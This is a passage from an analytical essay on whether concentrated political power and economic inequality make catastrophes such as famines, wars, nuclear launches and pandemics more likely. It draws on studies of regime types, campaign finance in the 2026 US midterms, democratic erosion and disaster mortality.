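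But monarchies were the most peaceful, even though many kings face few formal checks. Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. According to Kim, Lai and Slater think that limits on the leader make little difference, and that regimes without a strong party start conflicts to rally support at home. Debs and Goemans emphasise what happens to leaders after they lose office. A dictator who expects prison or death has more reason to refuse a compromise that might look weak.

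Most of these studies count militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force that kill nobody. A ruler who provokes many border incidents is not necessarily more likely to start a war that kills millions. Wars of that size are too rare to compare across four or five kinds of regime.

### Why averages of death counts mislead

A few events account for most of the deaths in these data. The 37 episodes of genocide and politicide between 1955 and 2001 killed about 14 million people, if we take the midpoint of each of Harff's estimates. Cambodia, East Pakistan (now Bangladesh), Afghanistan and the second Sudanese case account for about three fifths of those deaths. The mean death toll per episode was about 380,000, and the median was 60,000. The Chinese famine is not on the list because the government did not set out to destroy a particular group, but even the lowest of the three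 estimates of its death toll that Meng and colleagues cite is higher than the total for all 37 episodes.

Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. For many such quantities, the chance of exceeding a size x follows a power law above some minimum:

chance of exceeding x = (minimum / x)^a

The smaller the exponent a, the more common very deadly wars are. Aaron Clauset's 2018 study of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 implies an exponent of about 0.53 for the larger wars. At that exponent, wars with at least ten times a given death toll are only about 3.4 times as rare as wars with at least that toll.

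When a is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average, because larger events don't become rare fast enough to offset their size. Wars cannot kill more people than exist, so the true average is finite, but it depends heavily on disasters that may never have happened. If one war in a thousand killed a billion people and the rest killed 100,000 each, the true average would be 1.1 million. A historian with records of a hundred wars would have a 90% chance of seeing none of the giant ones, and would then estimate the average at 100,000.

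Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, estimated the size of this error from 565 conflicts over two thousand years. They fitted the tail of the distribution and capped the deaths from any one war at the world's population. They estimated that the true average death toll was at least 1.5 times the average in the records. A later version, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), gives a figure of at least three times. The estimate doubled between versions, which shows that the true average remains very uncertain even with two thousand years of records.

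Recent peace is also weak evidence that the danger has passed. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the gaps between large conflicts, and Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years before chance became an unlikely explanation. Current wars are hard to forecast too. PRIO (2025), a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that forecasts from its VIEWS project tend to be too low, and that the projected death toll for Sudan in 2026 more than doubled within a month.

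Comparisons between political systems have the same weakness. In Rummel's original figures, the Soviet Union, Communist China and Nazi Germany account for about 118 million of the 169 million deaths. All three had extremely concentrated power, but they also had radical ideologies and came out of war or revolution, and three cases are too few to separate these causes. The good record of democracies is also weak evidence about how often they cause the worst disasters. If democracies caused a disaster on the scale of the Chinese famine once every 300 years, there would still be a 72% chance of a century without one.

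### One person's authority over nuclear weapons

Nuclear war is probably the worst event that a single person could cause today. A 2022 study led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, because soot would block sunlight and make harvests fail.

In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear attack. Officers confirm that the order comes from the president, but neither Congress nor the defence secretary can veto it. If satellites and radar detected incoming missiles, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. Britain and France also leave the decision to one elected leader. A country can therefore divide power over taxes and roads among hundreds of people but leave its most dangerous decision to one person. Datasets that classify these countries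 as democracies don't capture this concentration of power.

The president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons began partly as a restraint. After the bombing of Nagasaki, Harry Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without the president's permission, which took the decision away from the generals. Under sole authority, only the president can order a launch, and nobody can block that order. A country could keep the first rule and drop the second by requiring another official to agree.

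This would help less if the two people tended to make the same mistakes. If each would wrongly approve a launch in 1% of false alarms, and their errors were independent, both would approve in one false alarm in 10,000. But they would probably be looking at the same faulty radar data. If the correlation between their errors were 0.3, both would approve in about one in 330, roughly a third as often as one person deciding alone.

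Supporters of sole authority argue that requiring a second person's approval could delay retaliation, and that an enemy who expected a delay might be more tempted to attack. The argument is much weaker for a first strike, when there is usually time to consult. Members of Congress have proposed requiring a declaration of war before any first use of nuclear weapons.

A second officer's objection may have prevented the use of a nuclear weapon during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine to force it to the surface. By one crew member's account, the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, an officer of equal rank who happened to be on board, talked him out of it, though other accounts are less dramatic.

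### Mass death under democracies and weak states

Elected governments have also let large numbers of people die, usually people who could not vote for them. About a million people died in the Irish famine of 1845 to 1852. The United Kingdom had a powerful parliament and a lively press at the time, but few of the starving could vote. Two to three million people died in Bengal in 1943 under British rule. Sen found that many rural labourers there starved because they could not afford food, even though other regions had a surplus. Harff notes that white majorities in nineteenth-century Australia and the United States had democratic institutions while their governments destroyed indigenous peoples.

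Sen's argument can explain these cases, since neither elections nor newspapers protect people whom the government does not answer to. But it implies that who shares power matters more than how many do. Six hundred members of parliament in London were a real check on a prime minister, and their errors may have averaged out on questions about British taxes, but they did much less for a labourer in Bengal. King Leopold II of Belgium is an unusually clear example because he ruled under two systems at once. He was a constitutional monarch at home, but in the Congo, which he owned personally until 1908, millions of people may have died from the killing, hunger and disease caused by his agents' demands for rubber.

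Weak states are a harder problem for the claim, because their people may suffer from too little central power. Between 1928 and 1930, drought and war killed six to ten million people in northern China, where the new Nationalist government had limited control and organised little relief. In Ethiopia, the war in Tigray from 2020 to 2022 killed more than 600,000 people, according to the Alliance for Peacebuilding's *Trouble Has Horns to Hold* (2025). The Taiping civil war in nineteenth-century China killed at least 20 million, which is within the range of estimates for China's famine a century later. None of these disasters was the result of one secure ruler's mistake, but power was not widely shared either, since commanders with few checks led most of the armies.

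Harff's data suggest that disorder and unchecked rule are most dangerous together. All but one of the 37 genocides and politicides began during or soon after a violent upheaval, and autocracies in crisis were several times as likely as democracies in crisis to commit one. On this evidence, a dictator fighting for survival is much more dangerous to a minority than one who feels secure. The Chinese famine does not fit the pattern because it happened in peacetime under a government that controlled almost the whole country.

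## How unequal wealth becomes unequal power

Stalin and Mao did not need private fortunes, because they controlled the state and the state controlled almost everything else. The evidence about rulers with few checks therefore counts against economic inequality only if great wealth gives some people power over others, or if an unequal society is more likely to end up with an unchecked ruler.

### How unequal income and wealth are

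According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest tenth of humanity receives more than half of all income and owns three quarters of all wealth, while the poorer half owns 2% of all wealth. The richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much as the poorer half. Their share of the world's wealth has grown from almost 4% in 1995 to over 6%. Since the 1990s, the largest fortunes have grown by about 8% a year, fast enough to double every nine years.

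These global figures are a poor guide to political influence, because much of the inequality they measure is between countries. A dentist in Toronto probably belongs to the richest tenth of humanity but has no special influence over Canadian politics. Inequality within countries matters more, and economists disagree about how much it has grown.

The best-known dispute is over the top 1%'s share of US income after taxes and transfers. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman (2018) estimated that it had risen from about 9% around 1980 to nearly 16% in 2014. Gerald Auten and David Splinter (2024) estimated that it was just under 9% in 2019, little different from the early 1960s.

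Both teams start from tax returns, which leave out a large part of national income, and they disagree about who receives the missing part. Piketty and his colleagues assume that people hide business income roughly in proportion to what they report, which assigns much of it to the rich. Auten and Splinter rely on tax audits, which suggest that more of it belongs to people further down the income distribution. Piketty and his colleagues reply that ordinary audits miss the most sophisticated evasion. Auten and Splinter also adjust for a 1986 tax reform that encouraged business owners to report profits on their personal returns instead of leaving them inside companies. Without that adjustment, some owners would appear to have grown richer only because they reported their profits differently.

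This dispute is about the yearly incomes of more than a million households. The largest political donors number at most a few hundred, and they can spend from their wealth, so the dispute has little bearing on how much they can give. It matters more for the claim that ordinary voters in unequal countries lose faith in democracy.

### Campaign money

Rich people supply much of the money in politics even where elections are fairly cheap. The World Inequality Lab reports that the richest tenth of citizens provide most political donations in France and South Korea. American donors can give far more. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, outside groups have been able to raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* (Brunet, 2026) found that the forty largest midterm donors now give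 more money and disclose less about it. Cryptocurrency companies have joined the list and labour unions have dropped off it.

Donations buy access to officials. In an experiment published by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with some of its members. It told randomly chosen offices that these people were campaign donors, and told the others only that they lived in the district. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when their office was told the people were donors.

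It is harder to show that money wins elections. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) reports that the better-funded side won 330 of 366 contests for Congress, but incumbents and favourites attract more money and would often have won without it. In 1994, the economist Steven Levitt tried to avoid this problem by studying rematches between the same two candidates, whose personal appeal stayed roughly the same. He found that changes in their spending had very little effect on the vote.

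### The 2026 midterm elections

Political advertisers spent more than $12 billion before the November 2026 elections, the first midterms to exceed a presidential cycle in ad spending, according to *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026). *Billionaires Buying Elections* (Welch, 2026), published by a group that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, reports that 170 billionaire families had spent over $1.7 billion by late August, compared with $1 billion in the whole 2022 cycle.

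Elon Musk gave more than $445 million to Republican causes by mid-October 2026. Mesa (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* that no donor had ever spent more in one cycle. Over $200 million of it went into the Senate race in Texas, which a Democrat won for the first time since 1988. In 2024, Musk gave over $291 million to Donald Trump and other Republicans, and Trump won. Cameron (2026), in *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk’s political influence*, describes the 2026 result as a sign of his declining influence. But we can't tell from two elections whether his money affected either result.

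Political donations are cheap for the very rich. Musk was nearly a trillionaire, so his record-breaking donations were about 0.05% of his wealth. A household with $200,000 would spend the same proportion by giving $100, and could easily afford to lose and try again.

The AI industry's campaign groups also did badly. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched with around $100 million to oppose strict regulation. Its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It spent $4.8 million backing the losing Republican in South Carolina's Senate race (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By Gage's count in *The AI Factions* (2026), the network entered two other competitive races and lost both. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged the industry's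 groups ineffective and expected members of Congress to fear them less as a result.

This was a weak test of the power of money, because Democrats flipped more than forty House seats. A rival network called Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and has large donations from the AI company Anthropic, backed candidates of both parties. The Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans lost, as one would expect from the national swing alone. By Gage's figures, the industry's groups were also outspent, with $27.9 million against $44.4 million from groups that wanted tighter rules. In one Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

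Election results can't measure the effect of the fear Hashim mentions. If a senator drops a bill because a wealthy group might fund an opponent, the group has changed policy without spending anything.

We can roughly estimate the concentration index for influence over Congress by supposing that influence is exactly proportional to campaign money. By Semblen's figures, candidates raised $3.33 billion and outside groups spent $3.69 billion. Musk's donations would be about 6% of the total, and the index would be around 0.005, the same as for 200 equal deciders. The 25 largest donors to outside groups gave at least $1.03 billion, of which $849 million went to the Republican side. If all the donors behind that $849 million acted as one person, the index would still be only about 0.016, the same as for about 60 equal deciders. Since most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first handful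 of people, this much concentration in campaign money would not make a country's decisions much more erratic. But the calculation ignores close elections, in which a small share of the money might decide which party controls Congress.

### Lobbying, television and public office

Lobbying seems to work best on narrow questions that few voters follow. In 2009, Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz studied companies that had lobbied for a temporary American tax break on foreign profits. They calculated that the companies saved about $220 for every dollar they spent lobbying for it.

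Such returns can't be typical. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why companies spent so little on politics if money could buy policies worth billions. They concluded that most campaign donations are a way of taking part in politics, like joining a party, rather than an investment. Money matters less when both sides of an issue are organised. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for a 2009 book and found that the better-funded side had only a slight advantage. The existing policy usually survived, which suits people already doing well under it.

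Owning a television channel can have a larger effect. During Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV, owned by the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky, was the only national channel independent of the government. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2011) compared similar places with and without access to its signal and estimated that NTV reduced the government party's vote share by about nine percentage points. But Gusinsky soon lost this power. Prosecutors had him arrested in 2000, he left the country, and the state-controlled gas company took over NTV the next year.

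Some rich people seek office themselves. Daniel Krcmaric and colleagues found in 2023 that more than 11% of the world's billionaires had held or sought political office. While Silvio Berlusconi was Italy's prime minister, he also owned the country's largest private television network. Money doesn't guarantee success, though. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money seeking the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination and won only the American Samoa contest.

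Donors can also receive political office as a reward. A commentary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies' Deaton Review of Inequality notes a clear link in Britain between large donations and membership of the House of Lords. This is objectionable in a democracy, but each donor gets one seat among hundreds, in a chamber that can usually only delay laws.

### Companies that governments depend on

In 2022, Ukraine's army relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk later said he had refused a Ukrainian request to activate the service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. He may have been right about the danger, but one businessman had decided whether a country at war could carry out an operation.

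This power is much closer to one-person rule than a campaign donation is, because no other donor's money offsets it. It is also hard to see in wealth statistics, because it came from Musk's control of SpaceX rather than the size of his fortune. The two often go together, since many of the largest fortunes belong to founders who kept control of their companies. Governments can limit the danger by using several suppliers or signing contracts that require a company to provide its service. This is difficult when only one company has the technology, which is also a worry about advanced AI.

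### Whose preferences become policy

Researchers can also study whose wishes governments follow without tracing the channels of influence. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002 about whether the United States should adopt a particular policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with average incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and checked whether the government adopted the policy within four years.

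The views of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when considered alone, but when Gilens and Page put all three in the same regression, the views of average citizens had almost no effect. The government adopted a policy change about 18% of the time when a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four fifths did. With the other groups' views held constant, the adoption rate stayed at around 30% regardless of how many average citizens supported the change. Newspapers widely reported this as proof that the United States was an oligarchy.

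Critics replied that the middle class and the affluent mostly want the same things. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time. With so few cases, chance could easily produce that result even if the two groups had equal influence.

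Peter Enns (2015) similarly argued that average citizens can get much of what they want even if the government listens only to the affluent, because the two groups may prefer the same policies. Suppose 70% of the affluent and 60% of the middle class support one policy, while 40% and 30% support another. A government that listened to either group alone would favour the first policy. Omar Bashir (2015) added that Gilens and Page's method could miss real influence by average citizens, and that their model explained only about 7% of the variation in which policies passed.

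Agreement between the groups doesn't show who has power, however, because a group with no influence still gets what it wants when a powerful group wants the same thing. Many of the 185 disagreements were also narrow, with just over half of one group in favor and just under half of the other. In earlier work, Gilens found that when the groups' support differed by at least ten percentage points, policy followed the affluent and had little relation to the views of the middle class.

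Research on other countries suggests a smaller but fairly common bias. In a 2024 systematic review, Mads Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard found that most studies show governments responding more to the rich than to the poor, though the results depend a lot on how researchers build their statistical models. Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell compared many countries in a paper titled *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found a similar bias in Germany, where campaigns are far cheaper, so donations probably don't fully explain it. Members of parliament tend to be well-off graduates and may share the views of people like them.

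Even if Gilens and Page were completely right, their result would barely support the argument about extreme outcomes. The richest tenth of American adults is about 26 million people. A government that obeyed only them would be unfair to everyone else, but the errors of 26 million people average out as well as those of 260 million, unless the rich make much more similar mistakes. Ordinary surveys include too few billionaires to show whether policy follows the preferences of a much smaller group.

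### Unequal countries and the erosion of democracy

Inequality might also lead to concentrated power by making voters more willing to elect leaders who dismantle checks on their own power. Rau and Stokes tested this in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (2024), using data on 92 democracies from 1995 to 2020. They counted a democracy as eroding when an elected leader weakened the courts or legislature, and also weakened the constraints that voters, journalists and civic groups impose. They found 23 such episodes in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average.

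They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient of income after taxes and transfers, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has it all. It was 26.4 in Sweden and 38.4 in the United States in 2017. This means that the incomes of two randomly chosen people differed on average by 53% of the mean income in Sweden and 77% in the United States. Rau and Stokes's simplest model is

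log odds of erosion = −4.93 + 0.067 × Gini coefficient

Each extra point of inequality multiplies the odds of democratic erosion by about 1.07. The estimated chance that a democracy is eroding in a given year is 4% at Sweden's level of inequality, 8.4% at the United States' level and 31% at the level of South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. The statistical uncertainty is considerable, and the difference in inequality between Sweden and the United States could multiply the odds by anything from 1.5 to 3.3.

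These figures count every year in which erosion is under way, even if it began long before. If each episode lasts nine years, the chance that a new one begins is only about 0.5% a year at Sweden's level of inequality and 1% at the American level. Over 25 years, the chance of a new episode is roughly 11% at Sweden's level and 22% at the American level.

The association held in more than a hundred versions of the analysis, including ones that adjusted for national income, the age of the democracy and the quality of its bureaucracy. It also held when Rau and Stokes compared each country with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries, such as those between Scandinavia and Latin America, can't explain it. But that comparison relies mainly on the 22 countries whose democracies eroded, and a third factor that changes over time could still be responsible. For example, if factories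 close across a region, incomes may become more unequal and voters may turn to a strongman because they have lost their jobs, whatever happens to the rich.

Rau and Stokes think it unlikely that democratic erosion causes inequality, and some of their cases support this view. Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador both weakened democratic checks, but incomes became more equal while they governed. Researchers still disagree about how inequality and democratic erosion are related. Schechtl (2025), in a study of the fifty American states, calls the evidence inconclusive, partly because most of it compares countries and measures income rather than wealth.

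Rau and Stokes found that the share of wealth owned by the richest 1% predicted democratic erosion slightly better than any measure of income, but the difference was too small to show that wealth matters more.

One explanation is that inequality erodes democracy by making people feel left behind. They become hostile to the other party and lose confidence in courts and parliaments, so a leader can attack those institutions without losing much support. This can happen without rich people buying power. Inequality still had an effect after adjusting for hostility between parties, so it may also erode democracy in other ways. If resentment is the main cause, limits on campaign donations would do little to prevent the erosion, and the leader who gains power may be an enemy of the rich.

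### Wealth without power, and power without wealth

Sweden has a fairly equal distribution of income but, by some estimates, one of the most unequal distributions of wealth in Europe. The Wallenberg family has controlled many of its largest companies for generations, partly through shares with extra votes. Yet the Social Democrats governed for most of the twentieth century, with support from powerful unions, and built one of the world's most generous welfare states. The welfare state helps to explain the unequal wealth, because people who can count on public pensions and health care have less reason to save. Rich Swedes do have influence, and the country abolished its inheritance tax in the 2000s and its wealth tax soon afterwards, but real power over the country's decisions is not limited to a few people.

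Communist Czechoslovakia, by contrast, combined low income inequality with concentrated power. Its income Gini coefficient in the 1980s was around 20, well below Sweden's today, although such figures leave out officials' access to special shops and better flats. A few party leaders made the important decisions, and citizens could not remove them.

The economist Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that private wealth protects dissent, because critics of a government need somebody other than the government to pay for their printing. NTV, for example, gave Russian voters a view of the war in Chechnya that state television did not. But its fate shows that a few rich men are a weak check on a determined ruler. In 2003, Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, who had been funding opposition parties. He spent ten years in prison and lost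 his oil company. In countries like Russia, great wealth often depends on the ruler's favour, so fortunes and political power may be correlated because power produces the fortunes.

How much influence money buys depends heavily on a country's laws and institutions. Axelsen and Nielsen make this point about the United States and Europe in *What's Wrong With Extreme Wealth?*, and warn that the rich can use their influence to change the rules in their own favour. A country like Sweden could therefore gradually become one where money buys much more influence.

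Extreme wealth gives individuals more direct power than other forms of inequality do, especially when it comes with control of a television network or a company that the state can't do without. Ordinary income inequality, such as a surgeon earning five times as much as a cleaner, doesn't give anyone that kind of power. It may matter more by weakening support for democratic checks, and the statistical evidence for that is broader, but the effect is moderate. Rau and Stokes estimate that a democracy as unequal as the United States would be eroding in fewer than one year in ten. Erosion also usually stops well short of the unchecked rule that produced the worst famines. Of Rau and Stokes's 22 eroding democracies, only Venezuela had become an autocracy by 2020 in the dataset they used to classify political systems.

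## Whether unequal societies cope worse with shocks

Income inequality could also make catastrophes more likely without giving anyone much power. Suppose two towns on the same river have the same average income. In one, nearly everyone helps pay for a flood wall and leaves home when the council warns them to. In the other, the rich live on the hill and vote against paying for a wall, while the poor live by the water and ignore warnings from a council they distrust. The same flood will kill more people in the second town, even though no single person runs it.

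This mechanism widens the range of outcomes only at the bad end. A town that handles floods badly gains little in dry years beyond the money it saved by not building a flood wall, so its average outcome falls as its disasters get worse.

How much a loss of resilience raises the risk of disaster depends on how the sizes of shocks are distributed. Suppose inequality makes every loss 20% larger. If losses follow the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero, and a disaster is a loss more than three times that curve's standard deviation, disasters become 4.6 times as likely. If losses follow a power law with exponent a, multiplying them all by v multiplies the chance of exceeding any given loss by v^a. At the exponent of 0.53 that Clauset's data on wars imply, 20% larger losses make a disaster of any given size only 10% more likely. A moderate loss of resilience therefore has only a moderate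 effect on the odds of the worst outcomes when shocks differ enormously in size, as wars and pandemics do.

### From unequal incomes to existential risk

Schmidt and Juijn give the fullest version of this argument. They argue that income inequality raises existential risk, but not that it raises variance, since they don't suggest that unequal societies also have a better chance of an unusually good future. They ask what would happen if a typical rich country became somewhat more equal, and leave aside how it might do so.

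They present the long-run part of their case "somewhat speculatively", and they include evidence they would consider too weak for an ordinary policy question. They argue that nobody can run experiments on human extinction, and that ignoring weak evidence would mean ignoring the distant future. They also note that experts often estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at between 10% and 20%. If more equal incomes lowered a 10% risk to 9.9%, many longtermists would consider that an enormous benefit.

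Their argument has five parts, which concern climate change, public institutions, conflict, moral culture and economic growth.

Recent studies find that in rich countries, greater income inequality goes with higher carbon emissions, after adjusting for national income. People in unequal countries may work longer hours and buy more to keep up with others, and polluting industries may find it easier to block regulation. In poor countries, lower inequality goes with higher emissions, because a family that escapes poverty may buy its first car. Schmidt and Juijn think climate change could contribute to other existential risks by causing conflicts over water or driving people from their homes, though it is probably not the greatest existential risk itself.

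Good government has been compared to a strong immune system, which protects against diseases nobody has identified yet. A country with competent public services can prepare for pandemics, floods and dangers nobody has thought of. Inequality could weaken those services through elite capture, in which a wealthy minority uses public institutions for its own ends, or by making people less willing to trust one another and pay for things everyone needs.

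The argument about conflict has more steps. Inequality may polarise politics, polarisation may lead to violence within and between countries, and conflict makes it more likely that somebody will use nuclear or biological weapons, deliberately or by accident. For the first step, Schmidt and Juijn cite a correlation of up to 0.95 between income inequality and polarisation in the US House of Representatives. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because inequality and polarisation both fell in the middle of the twentieth century and rose again from the 1970s, and any two quantities that follow the same long curve will be highly correlated, whatever causes them. Schmidt and Juijn accept that a third factor or reverse causation probably explains at least some of the correlation.

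They also suggest that societies committed to equality encourage solidarity, which might extend to foreigners and future generations. Such societies might then develop the collective wisdom to handle dangerous technologies before they need it. The evidence is that more equal countries give more foreign aid and score better on an index of peacefulness, but this is weak evidence that they would manage a new weapon more wisely.

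Schmidt and Juijn think inequality probably slows economic growth in rich countries, so inequality might make the world safer if growth is dangerous. Faster growth could bring dangerous technologies sooner, but it also pays for vaccines and gives countries more reason to cooperate. Schmidt and Juijn don't reach a firm view on which effect is larger.

### Rich donors who pay to prevent catastrophes

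One objection is that wealthy philanthropists fund a large part of the research on existential risk, so a more equal society might have less of it. Schmidt and Juijn reply that this funding requires only that some people are very rich, not that income gaps are wide across the whole population or that a rich elite controls the government. They argue that a moderate reduction in income inequality would leave plenty of large donors.

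A related objection is that the rich are more patient than other people and might therefore govern with the distant future in mind. Schmidt and Juijn answer that waiting ten years for a good return on shares is very different from caring about people who will live in a thousand years. Industries such as oil and weapons are also well organised, and their political interests are mostly short-term. If an elite took over a government for good purposes, the public might be unable to remove it when those purposes changed.

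The reply about donors is convincing, but it weakens another part of their case. A reform that leaves enough large fortunes to fund research also leaves enough to fund lobbying, so it would do little to prevent elite capture. The argument for more equal incomes then depends mostly on trust and polarisation. Anyone worried about the political influence of the rich would need to reduce the largest fortunes and accept the possible loss of donations.

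### Trust and democracy

A 2026 preprint, *Inequality's contribution to global catastrophic risk*, draws on research about societal collapse and modern disasters, and concludes that redistributing wealth is necessary to avoid the worst catastrophes. Jehn (2026), a co-author, describes two ways inequality raises the risk. It destroys trust and discourages people from sharing information, which makes it harder for any society to act together. It is also especially damaging to democracies, which, according to the preprint, invest more than any other form of government in preventing global catastrophes.

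This case is broader than Schmidt and Juijn's because it covers past as well as present societies and isn't limited to income. In an earlier book chapter, *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, Jones similarly urged researchers to study global justice and inequality alongside the individuals who might cause a catastrophe.

The pathway through democracy requires strong links from income inequality to democratic erosion and from democracy to preparation. Rau and Stokes's results support the first link, but the effect they found is moderate. For the second, *Democratic resilience*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that several democracies cover global hazards in their national risk assessments, but a country can assess a hazard without preparing for it. Britain had listed an influenza pandemic among its gravest risks for more than a decade before 2020, and COVID-19 still killed more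 than 200,000 people there.

### Earthquakes and building codes

In an influential 2005 study, the economist Matthew Kahn compared disaster deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had about as many natural disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths. Kahn estimated that if income per person rose from $2,000 to $14,000 in a country of 100 million people, 764 fewer of them would die in disasters each year. Democracies and countries with more equal incomes also had fewer deaths, even compared with equally rich countries.

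Building codes may be part of the explanation. In *Earthquake fatalities* (2005), Nejat Anbarci, Monica Escaleras and Charles Register studied 269 large earthquakes and argued that poverty and inequality increase the death toll by preventing collective action. A rich family can pay for a strong house itself, and a poor one can't afford to build to a higher standard, so neither has much reason to support a strict building code. Where most people have middling incomes, they can more easily agree on a standard and share the cost. After adjusting for each earthquake's magnitude, depth and distance from cities, the three researchers found more deaths where poverty and inequality were greater.

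Unequal countries can protect themselves from shocks. In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti killed at least 100,000 people, and possibly more than 300,000. A month later, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy but killed around 525. Chile had enforced strict building codes for decades, even though its incomes were among the most unequal of any fairly rich country. Inequality may still make such codes harder to adopt.

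Schmidt and Juijn consider Kahn's result somewhat indicative of how societies would handle a global catastrophe. It may be weaker evidence than they think, because the countries that are safest in an earthquake are not necessarily safest in every crisis. Haiti also received doctors and food from abroad, which nobody could send if every country were in crisis at once.

### Economic slumps

Dani Rodrik (1999) asked why growth collapsed in many developing countries after the mid-1970s, while others that faced the same rises in oil prices and interest rates recovered quickly. His explanation was that a shock does more damage when people fight over who should pay for it:

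fall in growth = external shock × (latent social conflict / institutions for managing conflict)

Suppose a fall in export prices would by itself lower growth by one percentage point. In a country with twice the usual level of latent conflict and institutions half as strong as usual, growth would fall by four points. If that country's institutions were instead twice as strong as usual, growth would fall by only one point.

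Rodrik used income inequality and ethnic divisions as signs of latent conflict. He judged institutions by measures such as the rule of law, democratic rights and spending on social insurance. Growth fell most between 1960–75 and 1975–89 in countries that were deeply divided and had weak institutions. South Korea and Brazil fit the theory well. Both depended heavily on imported oil and had authoritarian governments for most of the period, but incomes were fairly equal in South Korea and extremely unequal in Brazil. South Korea's income per person roughly doubled during the 1980s, while Brazil had a debt crisis and very high inflation and ended the decade no richer than it began.

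A comparison of two countries isn't conclusive, since they also differed in schooling, industrial policy and much else. But the formula explains why Chile could be unequal and still cope well with earthquakes. It implies that inequality is most dangerous where institutions are weak, so the results for developing countries probably overstate the danger in the rich countries that Schmidt and Juijn discuss.

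Andrew Berg and Jonathan Ostry, economists at the International Monetary Fund, studied how long spells of rapid growth last, counting only those of at least five years. In 2011 they reported that when a country moved ten places toward the more equal end of a ranking of 100 countries by income inequality, the expected length of its growth spell rose by half. In a 2014 study with Charalambos Tsangarides, they found that each extra point of inequality on the Gini coefficient raised the risk that a spell would end in a given year by about 6%. Ten extra points would therefore raise a yearly risk of 10% to about 18%, and shorten the expected spell from ten years to less than six.

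Research on average growth has produced less agreement. A 2014 review by Federico Cingano for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that studies linking inequality to faster growth were about as common as studies linking it to slower growth. In Cingano's analysis of OECD countries, each one-point fall in the Gini coefficient went with about 0.15 percentage points more growth a year. The gap between the poorest 40% and everyone else accounted for the effect, and growth was no slower where the very rich had pulled further ahead. This suggests that growth suffers when many people can't afford education or training, and that a few enormous fortunes make little difference to it. Recessions are also much less severe than catastrophes, so these studies are better evidence about how societies share losses than about whether they would survive a very large one.

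### COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic tested nearly every country at about the same time. There is only weak evidence for the claim by UNAIDS (2025), the United Nations programme on HIV and AIDS, that more unequal countries suffered significantly higher death rates from the disease.

The main study behind the claim that unequal societies cope worse with shocks is *Income inequality and pandemics* (Ataguba, Birungi and colleagues, 2023). It uses excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without a pandemic, because many countries recorded COVID-19 deaths badly. Inequality was associated with more excess deaths only after the researchers adjusted for region, income group and health spending, not in the raw data. After these adjustments, a Gini coefficient ten points higher was associated with about 25 more deaths per 100,000 people in 2020 and 2021, compared with an average of 73.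 The true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 46.

In *Does economic inequality really worsen pandemics*, the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, could not reproduce the result using revised estimates of excess deaths. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, studied 32 countries, most of them fairly rich, and adjusted for the age of their populations.

| Analysis | Period | Inequality of | Result | Statistically significant |
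|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ataguba and colleagues | 2020–21 | Income before taxes | 25 more deaths per 100,000 for ten Gini points | Yes |
| Cato Institute, revised data | 2020–21 | Income before taxes | 8 more | No |
| Cato Institute, longer period | 2020–23 | Income before taxes | 6.5 fewer | No |
| Madden | 2020–22 | Income after taxes | Rank correlation of 0.11 | No |

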